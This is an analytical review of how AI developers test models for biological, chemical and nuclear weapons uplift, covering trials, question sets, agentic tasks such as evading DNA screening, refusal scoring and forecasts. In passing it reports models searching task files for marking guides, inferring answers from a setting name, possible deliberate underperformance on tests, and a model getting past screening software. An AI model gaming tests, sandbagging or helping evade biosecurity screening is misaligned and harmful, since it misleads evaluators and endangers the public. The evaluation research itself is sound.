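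Practitioners want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for as long as a trial lasts. This would prevent unannounced changes, but it would also make the trial less realistic, because people normally switch to better models as soon as they can. Zhang and colleagues chose realism and added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through their trial. Only 11% of participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results.

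Control groups are a bigger worry, because their members can easily use AI when they are not supposed to. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 25% with a model. If one in ten members of the control group secretly uses a model and benefits as much as the people given one, the control group's success rate rises to 7%. The measured gain falls only from 20 percentage points to 18, but the risk ratio falls from 5 to about 3.6.

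The interviewees suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty after the trial in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Rewards for good results make cheating more tempting. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people who answered written questions by the hour, with no bonus, and argue that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them less reason to try hard, which makes them poor stand-ins for a motivated attacker.

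A control group is hard to define, even when its members follow the rules, because so many ordinary tools now contain AI. Anthropic says that it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. That baseline is clear, but a control group recruited in 2026 has to search the internet of 2026. As the internet and other everyday tools improve, the control group's results will improve too, and the measured uplift may shrink while the danger grows. One interviewee compared this to the frog that does not notice the water slowly heating.

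Outsiders often can't tell how well a developer has dealt with these problems. One interviewee complained that system cards may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or wrote a plan. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 trials at all, because of security or commercial secrecy. Practitioners suggest giving full details to a small group of trusted reviewers and a shorter account to everyone else. This seems workable, since publishing group sizes and time limits would not help an attacker.

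Participants' skill with AI also varies, and it is changing quickly. A novice who has never used a chatbot may get little out of one at first but might do much better after six months of practice. Organisers can measure this skill beforehand and randomise high-skill and low-skill participants separately, so that neither arm of the trial gets more than its share of experienced users. They can also train everyone, as Active Site did with its four-hour course.

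These remedies make the comparison fairer, but organisers still have to decide how skilled participants should be at using AI. One interviewee pointed out that trials usually measure how well people use AI today, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it over the next few years. Letting one group practise with the model for several weeks before the trial would give a better idea, but many people would probably have moved on to a newer model by the time the results were ready.

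## Question sets and automated tasks

Question sets need no participants, so they avoid most of the problems of running a trial. But a score is only as informative as the questions, and good questions are hard to write.

### Making a question set

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation made the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio wanted to test skills that a weapon-maker would need, but a question that taught those skills would be dangerous. It therefore asked about methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

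It then recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on problems they had faced in the laboratory. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it.

A harmless question in the same format might describe a cook who makes strawberry jam from very ripe fruit, with half the usual sugar and no lemon juice, and finds that it is still runny when cold. The test-taker would then pick the true statements from a list.

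- A. Too little sugar can stop jam from setting.
- B. Very ripe strawberries contain more pectin, which makes jam set, than underripe ones.
- C. Adding lemon juice and boiling the jam again may help.
- D. Boiling off more of the water may help.
- E. A week in the fridge will make the jam set.

The answer is A, C and D. A reviewer might object that a fridge does thicken jam a little, and the writer would then have to reword E.

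SecureBio also removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This step would remove the jam question, because many websites explain what to do about runny jam. It also partly substitutes for a control group, since a model adds little by supplying an answer that a search engine can supply too.

To gauge how hard the remaining questions were, SecureBio had virologists answer those in their own areas of expertise. The virologists, who numbered 36 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scored only 22.1% on average.

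Much of the reason is that each question has between four and ten statements and is marked all-or-nothing. Someone who picked A and C in the jam question but missed D would get no marks. Guessing at random on that question would succeed once in 32 tries, compared with once in four on an ordinary four-option multiple-choice question.

This marking also makes modest differences in knowledge look large. Suppose every question has seven statements, and someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. They get full credit on a question with probability p⁷. A score of 22% then corresponds to judging 81% of the statements correctly, and a score of 55% to judging 92%.

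Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and nobody runs the experiments to check it. SecureBio thinks individual experts scored poorly because they were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. The models may share a mistake, or the official answer may be wrong. It is hard to find an expert who can settle this, because the models outscore nearly all of them.

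### What three common sets demand

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests. They found that the developers most often used the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of two other question sets, WMDP and LAB-Bench.

| Set | Original purpose | What a model has to do |
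|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | To help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information | Recall facts, in multiple-choice questions |
| LAB-Bench | To measure how useful models are as biology research assistants | Read figures, work with genetic sequences and find errors in protocols, in multiple-choice questions |
| Virology Capabilities Test | To measure practical help with virology | Work out what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next, often from an image |

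Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test by far the most informative of the three. They think WMDP, which has 1,273 biology questions, often reads like a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, the model must find errors inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make in practice, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

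The format of a question can affect a model's score as much as its content. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to write a short answer instead of choosing one. On this version, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% in September 2026, well below the 54% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert. Astra passed the expert mark on the other three tests for OpenAI's novice threshold. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, models do better when they write their own answers than when they have to select every true statement.

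### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, about twice the experts' average. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken the test when SecureBio tested it. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the score for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's results.

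| Who took the test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | By April 2025 | 22.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

The highest figure is 61%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking. It comes from the *Virology Capabilities Test* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects scores. Grok is the only model on that page, so the figure is less reliable than the others.

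Scores rose quickly until spring 2026 but have changed little since. Small differences between the newer models mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order even though neither model had changed.

SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. That margin is too small to include more than the variation between repeated runs. A different set of 322 equally well-written questions could easily have given a score five points higher or lower. Comparisons between models on the same questions are more precise, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence that one model knows more virology.

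SecureBio released a new version of the test, with 279 questions, in July 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the new version's 107 text-only questions for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The best model scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. Models that no company can monitor or withdraw therefore now also reach expert-level scores.

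### How to count a refusal

A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly. One of OpenAI's sets has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with refusals and evasive answers counted as wrong, and 90% with them counted as right. Judging by these figures, it answered 38 questions correctly and refused or evaded 16. Leaving out those 16, it scored 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore falls below the expert mark of 80% only if refusals and evasive answers count as wrong.

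OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which is the cautious choice for a safety test, while Reflection AI counts them as wrong on the Virology Capabilities Test. Leaving refusals out could skew the score, because models may refuse the most dangerous questions, and those could be harder or easier than the rest.

A model can also appear to refuse but still help. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative and then gave much of the answer anyway. The best solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access. Even these versions aren't perfect, as Anthropic's still occasionally refused or underperformed.

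### Saturation and memorised answers

Ho and Berg found that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the sets to show which was more capable. Anthropic had also called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, because Anthropic's model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. A question set can still show which model is more capable after models beat experts on it, but it can no longer rule out expert-level knowledge.

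But a set can also saturate well below 100% if some of its official answers are wrong. All-or-nothing marking makes this worse, because one wrong statement spoils the whole question. If 5% of the statements had the wrong official answer, a perfect model would score only about 70% on questions with seven statements:

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

If about 7.5% of the statements were faulty, a perfect model could score at most 58%, roughly where the best models are now. SecureBio's reviewers should have caught most errors, and Ho and Berg think it implausible that half the questions are faulty, but even a small share of faulty statements could explain why scores have levelled off. Having several experts recheck the questions that the best models all get "wrong" would help show whether it does.

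When models saturate a question set, evaluators usually turn to a harder one. SecureBio's World-Class Biology has 96 written-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. PhD-level biologists average less than 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, while Reflection AI's Beam scored 38%. Sol and Beam were only about two points apart on different versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, so the harder set seems to separate them much better. It may not do so for long, since another three or four gains of nine points would bring scores close to 100%.

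A high score can also come from memorised answers to particular questions, rather than from recall of facts about viruses, which is part of what these sets are meant to measure.

Keeping the questions and trial transcripts private makes this less likely. OpenAI never published its 60 questions on tacit knowledge. For another set, TroubleshootingBench, it asked scientists to write out protocols they had used themselves and to change at least several steps in any that came from a publication. But the risk of a leak grows with every developer that uses a private set.

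OpenAI's newer tests have models predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. In one, the model sees measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and predicts the rest. No published text contains the answers. They are measurements, which can be wrong but don't depend on what experts believe. Astra's best score was 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

However, nobody knows what score on these tests should cause alarm. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts, and says that choosing one was difficult. The tests also measure an ability that matters mainly for designing new biological agents, so they provide little evidence of whether a model could coach a novice through a known method.

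### Tasks with several steps

Answering questions is only a small part of most research. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three longer tasks in which a model works as an agent, meaning that it can write and run programs, use specialised software and correct its mistakes before it submits a result. In two of the tasks it can also search the web.

In the first task, the model has to design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In the second, it has to disguise a sequence so that DNA suppliers' screening software doesn't recognise it. In the third, it has to program a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The tasks cover several steps that someone might take to obtain a dangerous sequence. Software checks the finished work against fixed criteria and gives partial credit.

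| Task | Experts' average | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 75% | 94% |
| Evading screening | 22% | 44% | 78% |
| Programming a robot | 20% | 73% | 100% |

All eight models that Liu and colleagues tested outperformed the median expert on every task for which they had a usable score. Models were weakest on the screening task, which has no published method to follow, and several refused it altogether.

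However, the experts' scores are a low bar. Only 9 to 13 people completed each task, within a five-hour limit. All had at least two years of Python experience, but some still made coding errors. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing a program. The comparison shows only that models are better than these biologists at solving biology problems by writing programs.

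Liu and colleagues also tested whether success on a computer carries over to the laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot, using photographs of the robot's layout and instructions from the supplier of the materials. When a program failed to compile, a person showed the model the error message and asked for a correction. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the right DNA.

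This is better evidence than any score in a simulator, but it comes from only three attempts. A model that succeeded only 37% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The robot also did the manual work, so the result doesn't show whether a novice could do it by hand.

Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Beam succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts to design DNA fragments, but it solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. The second result is more relevant if an attacker can recognise a correct design, because they need only one success. Otherwise, the average success rate is a better guide.

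Automatic marking is consistent, but it may reward the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop the screening task because it doubts that a high score means the resulting DNA would work. It says the marking may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. A score for evading screening software also does not measure how practical the method is. SecureBio reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol reliably found a way past one commercial screening program, but that the method would be inconvenient to use in practice.

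Scores on the same task may not be comparable across developers. Anthropic counts how many of ten targets meet all five of its criteria, and Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one. Reflection AI has three other AI models judge each design and averages their scores. Either method could be reasonable, but a count of successful targets can't be compared directly with an average score.

Agents can also find clues that the test's makers accidentally left in it. In one of OpenAI's older tests, some early versions of a model used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct answers to expect. Reflection AI found that Beam and another model searched the files around their task for marking guides. The models found nothing useful, but evaluators have to read the records of an agent's actions before they can trust its score.

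### Chemical and nuclear tests

There are far fewer public tests for chemical and nuclear weapons than for biological weapons. WMDP has 408 chemistry questions, but they share the weaknesses of its biology questions. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for chemical weapons too. This saves effort but could mislead, because a model that is poor at diagnosing problems in virology might still be good at chemistry, which requires different knowledge.

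Expert opinion is an unreliable alternative. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Claude Mythos 5.1 thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but another expert rated it zero on Anthropic's five-level scale.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for nuclear weapons. The US secrecy rules that covered the Livermore physicists' work prevent a developer without cleared staff from writing realistic questions about weapon design or keeping the correct answers. A model's correct answer might also be secret. Government officials therefore have to write the questions and mark the answers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024.

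The developer may learn only the general result, and the public usually learns less, so outsiders largely have to trust the government's judgement. One of Anthropic's system cards covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on one page and biological tests on at least seven.

### What developers test and what they disclose

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests that AI companies had reported for their newest models. Question sets made up about 40% of the tests for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind. Ho and Berg could judge the quality of these sets because the sets' makers had published their methods and sample questions. They could say very little about the quality of most other tests.

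In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, the threshold for concern was five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not stated the maximum. Even so, Anthropic disclosed more than anyone else. Ho and Berg found no published information about biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

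They also identified two physical obstacles that the tests mostly missed: hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. They suspect that sceptics somewhat exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. Many people already have access to laboratories. The Active Site trial has since tested hands-on skill, but it supplied the laboratory and so did not test whether people could get access to one.

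Ho and Berg concluded that the tests made it plausible that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but were not strong evidence of it. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. That seems reasonable, since the tests can no longer rule out the danger.

Developers have some good reasons for saying little. A detailed marking guide could show an attacker which steps matter most, and Liu and colleagues withheld their instructions for the screening task for this reason. A published question can also end up in the next model's training data. But secrecy also protects a developer from criticism, and an attacker would gain nothing from knowing the maximum score on a test.

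McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that separates harmless details from dangerous ones. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, non-profits and AI companies, and drew up a checklist for reports on chemical and biological question sets. Among other things, a developer should state:

- how many questions there are, how it marks them, and what one of them looks like;
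- exactly which version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were on;
- how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the score is;
- who the human experts were, and how they took the test;
- what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed with its interpretation;
- how much time it had to interpret the results before release.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. This is a good answer to the argument for secrecy, provided the body is free to say that a test was poor.

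The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow every item on the list and still rely on a saturated question set. Readers would notice this more easily, though, because the developer would have to report the experts' scores and explain what a high score could rule out.

Better reporting also can't make up for a lack of independent tests. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, World-Class Biology and ABC-Bench. It also tests some of OpenAI's models before release, and two of its staff helped to write STREAM. It has this position because it did careful work that few others have attempted. But if its questions have a common flaw, that flaw will affect the results of several major developers.

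## What a result on a cheap test says about a costly one

Karnofsky argues for simple tests because a model that fails an easy test should also fail a harder one, though a model that passes may still be harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an easy test's result should change the estimated chance that the model would pass a harder one.

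### Ruling out and ruling in

The figures in this example are invented. Evaluators start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it could get novices through the hard test. A dangerous model passes the easy test 98% of the time, and a harmless one passes 60% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.10 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

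If it fails, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.02) ÷ (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.6%

Out of 1,000 such models, 638 would pass, and 98 of those would be dangerous. Of the 362 that failed, only 2 would be dangerous. A fail is therefore very reassuring, but a pass is only mildly worrying, because it raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 15%.

As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass. Once 95% of them do, a pass barely changes the 10% starting chance that a model is harmful. The table compares these cases with a harder question set and a laboratory trial, again using invented pass rates and the same starting chance. A model "passes" the laboratory trial if the trial finds a statistically significant gain.

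| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question set | 98% | 60% | 15% | 0.6% |
| The same set, nearly saturated | 98% | 95% | 10% | 4% |
| Harder question set | 98% | 30% | 27% | 0.3% |
| Laboratory trial | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |

A positive result in the laboratory trial is by far the best evidence that a model is dangerous, because few harmless models produce one. But a negative result is weaker evidence that a model is harmless than a negative result on a good question set, because a trial with 80% power misses one dangerous model in five.

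The same calculation shows how reassuring the Active Site result should be. Suppose someone had beforehand put a 10% chance on the models doubling novices' success rate and a 90% chance on their making no difference. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so its null result should lower the 10% to about 7%. If the 10% had instead been for a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%, which the trial would almost certainly have detected, the null result would lower it to less than 0.4%.

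The argument so far assumes that a dangerous model nearly always passes the easy test. Whether it does depends on the pass mark. Developers often use experts' scores as the mark, but nobody has shown that a novice's adviser has to be that good. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 41% on ProtocolQA, below the expert mark of 54%. An adviser who finds two errors in five might still help a persistent novice succeed, because the novice can try again. Failing with a score like that is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than scoring near zero.

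Adding more question sets helps less when their results are correlated. If a model passed five sets like the first one in the table, and the results were independent, the chance that it is dangerous would rise from 10% to about 56%. But METR notes that scores on many question sets appear highly correlated, even across different fields. If a model that passes one set nearly always passes the other four, the chance stays close to 15%.

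### Elicitation

A dangerous model can also fail because of poor elicitation, for example because evaluators left its safeguards on. If this happens 30% of the time, and harmless models still pass 60% of the time, a fail leaves the chance of danger at about 8%:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 8%

With good elicitation, the chance after a fail was 0.6%. Poor elicitation would probably make harmless models fail more often too. If their pass rate dropped to 43%, the chance after a fail would be about 5.5%, still roughly ten times as high as with good elicitation.

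Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly suspecting a harmless one. If it does 100 times as much, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. Failing the test would then justify releasing the model without safeguards if testers had elicited its abilities well, but not otherwise.

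Evaluators can do several things to get closer to a model's best performance:

- They can have people who know both the subject and the model write the prompts, and let the model make several attempts.
- They can give it web search, specialised software and anything else that a determined user could connect to it.
- They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from the relevant field.
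- They can switch off its safeguards, or use a helpful-only version.

Refusals alone can decide the result, as they did for Astra on OpenAI's questions about tacit knowledge.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and may need models and tools that attackers lack. A developer testing its own model before release has some of these advantages, because it can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. But it may have only a few weeks for testing, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and there may be many of them using different methods.

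Since some improvement after the test is likely, evaluators can add a safety margin by lowering the pass mark. For example, if they think better elicitation could add 15 points to a ProtocolQA score, they should lower the pass mark from 54% to 39%. Astra's 41% would then count as a pass and no longer be reassuring. The 15-point margin is a guess, though.

A safety margin also makes more harmless models pass, so the question set saturates sooner. Suppose the margin raises the pass rate from 70% to 98% for dangerous models and from 60% to 80% for harmless ones. A model that fails now has only a 1% chance of being dangerous, so a fail is informative again, but 82% of all models pass and need further testing.

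None of these remedies fully deals with a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. SecureBio adds that developers have a reason to keep scores low when a high score triggers costly safeguards.

### Why the three kinds of test disagree

The 2025 tests used several of the same models, so their designs can be compared fairly directly. OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on a question set. In the desk-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, o3 and similar models made novices more than three times as accurate. In the Active Site trial, models of the same generation did not significantly help novices complete the core laboratory tasks.

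*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It compares the laboratory trial's null result with the desk-based trial's odds ratio of 4.16. At a 5% success rate without models, the 95% interval for that odds ratio corresponds to risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate for a typical task was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The small size of the laboratory trial explains why its result was not significant, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two intervals barely overlap.

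Smaller trials fit the same pattern but add little to it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic that had only eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. In Anthropic's trials without laboratory work, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

One explanation for the gap is that the cheaper tests leave out physical work. Reflection AI concedes this about a small trial of its own, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with either its Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. It says the trial did not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, and that the result was not statistically significant. (The comparison with Kimi K3 adds another limitation. Two equally dangerous models would produce equally good plans, so the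 trial can show only whether Beam makes matters worse.)

But the evidence of uplift was strongest for cell culture, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. The analysis of participants' transcripts also found a lot of wrong advice about materials, although choosing materials for cloning is desk work. If missing manual skill were the main explanation, the models should have helped least with cell culture and most with choosing materials.

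Another explanation is that novices cannot get good answers out of a model or recognise bad ones. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most question sets and use the correct technical terms. A novice may not know those terms, or what to ask next. The desk-based trial provides some evidence for this explanation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models raised novices' average score by about 23 points, out of the 39 they could have gained by copying o3's answers.

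They could easily lose more than that in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that corrections of major errors were about 37 percentage points more common in answers that people wrote with models, and suggest that these corrections may explain more of the gain than the models' explanations do. The estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from 6 to 67 points). If it is right, it helps to explain the gap, because a model can read an error in a written answer, but in the laboratory the novice first has to notice that something looks wrong and then describe or photograph it.

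Changes in the Active Site participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' shortcomings rather than the difficulty of the work.

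The laboratory trial may also have understated what people experienced with AI models could achieve, though its data give little support for this. Such people did not gain significantly more from the models in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. METR says nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory.

Question sets can also understate how much a model helps. Zhang and colleagues note that most of them give a model one chance to answer, whereas a real user can spend hours comparing several models and refining a plan.

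These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for newer models. A model that gives fewer wrong answers removes the problem with cloning materials, even if novices are no better at spotting mistakes, but it does much less for someone who keeps contaminating their samples. If bad advice caused most of the gap, laboratory results should start to catch up with question-set scores as models improve. Judging from the transcripts, bad advice probably caused a good part of it, so it would be unwise to assume that the gap will last.

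Desk-based trials published in early 2024 found no significant gains, but those with models from 2025 have already found large ones. The earlier and later trials used different tasks and participants, so this is only weak evidence that laboratory results will change in the same way.

### Could forecasters predict the laboratory result?

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. All of them could draw on what cheaper tests had shown, so their accuracy gives some idea of how well informed people can predict a costly result from cheap evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core sequence:

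| Group | People | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virology experts | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate. Superforecasters came closest to the actual result, though they also expected a doubling. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups stayed in the same order more than three quarters of the time.

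The virologists were most wrong about novices without models. Their median forecast of that group's success rate was more than four times the actual rate. Their median forecast for novices with models was only a third higher than their forecast for novices without them. People who have done something for years may forget how hard it is to learn. The same mistake could distort evaluations, because evaluators rely on experts to judge whether a written plan would work for a novice and whether a proxy task is hard enough.

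The survey also asked how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

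Parry and colleagues then asked what would follow if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result. If 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk. If half the novices with models succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

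A simple model fits both answers. Suppose that a share f of the original risk rises in proportion to novices' success, and the rest stays constant. For the fivefold uplift,

0.3% × (1 − f + 5f) = 0.7%

which gives f ≈ 0.33. The tenfold rise to 50% gives f ≈ 0.37. So the forecasters answered roughly as if a third of the risk depended on what novices can do in a laboratory. Accidents at existing laboratories and attacks by trained people could account for much of the rest. Medians don't have to follow such a neat formula, but the answers are at least consistent with each other.

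The predictions about the trial are useful because they could be checked against its result. They show that the result was surprising, and they made it harder for anyone to claim afterwards to have expected it.

The outbreak forecasts are much less reliable. At 0.3% a year, such an outbreak would happen about once in 330 years, so nobody will ever have enough cases to tell 0.3% from 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and a drop of 0.1 percentage points is small by comparison. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, and people often move towards a group's opinion whether or not it is right. These forecasts can show which way informed people think a result should move the risk, and very roughly how far, but they cannot establish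 how large the risk is.

An earlier survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives another reason for caution. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The participants expected that to take until 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 could do it within months of the survey.

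So the condition had already been met when the 77 forecasters gave their first answers, yet their median was 0.3%. The panels and the exact questions differed, but the first panel had probably overestimated how alarming a high score would be. It is also odd that matching virologists on a question set multiplied the forecast risk by five, while a fivefold uplift in a laboratory only doubled it.

Forecasters have therefore underestimated models' progress on question sets and overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. After learning the laboratory results, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Given that record, a much larger rise would not be very surprising.

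### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio, which makes several of the most widely used question sets, defends them by ranking the kinds of evidence about AI and biological risk. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Theoretical arguments, for instance from the difficulties that past weapons programmes ran into.
2. Tests of a model on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks with specialised software.
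3. Trials that measure uplift in a real laboratory.
4. Actual attacks with a model's help, or near misses.

SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse a model successfully could almost have managed without it, so even after an attack, investigators would struggle to show that the model made the difference. The ranking also has no separate tier for desk-based trials. One reader of the post proposed adding them between the second and third tiers and having a trusted practitioner try out the finished protocols in a laboratory. The laboratory step would address the worst weakness of marking a plan on paper.

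SecureBio compares question sets to the test-tube studies that drug companies run before clinical trials. These studies are cheap and repeatable, and they help a company decide which drugs to take further, though they don't show that a drug works in patients. SecureBio argues that people who dismiss question sets altogether are demanding evidence that nobody can afford to produce as often as developers release models.

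The main objection is that these sets don't measure what a developer or government wants to know, which is whether someone could make a weapon with the model's help. A score on virology questions may have little to do with the obstacles that person would face. SecureBio accepts that the link between scores and actual harm is poorly understood. It also warns that a model's usefulness could jump suddenly while its scores rise steadily, as happened when AI systems for programming became reliable enough for everyday work.

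This objection is convincing when someone presents a high score as proof of danger. It is much weaker against a low score, but the best models no longer get low scores on most question sets. SecureBio's defence therefore depends on writing harder questions about skills that a novice's adviser needs, faster than models learn to answer them.

The same objection applies to laboratory trials. A trial can use the wrong participants, be too short or set too hard a task to detect a risk, and people may then take its result as evidence that there is no risk. SecureBio thinks the Active Site trial is the only one so far that was large enough to be informative. Even a good trial may not persuade someone who worries about a different kind of attacker, such as one with some training.

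SecureBio's most useful proposal is that researchers look for "correlates of uplift", question-set results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can stand in for protection against a disease. If researchers found such correlates, a few good trials could make many cheap tests much more informative.

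There is currently too little data to determine how uplift changes with a model's score. Researchers need laboratory results for several models with different scores. The Active Site trial provides only one overall result, because its participants could switch freely between models.

Researchers can start with the mistakes in the trial's transcripts, several of which newer models no longer make. To predict uplift from that improvement, they would still have to assume that novices would have followed the better advice and then succeeded in the lab, and only another trial can check that.

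## Cost, calendar time and release decisions

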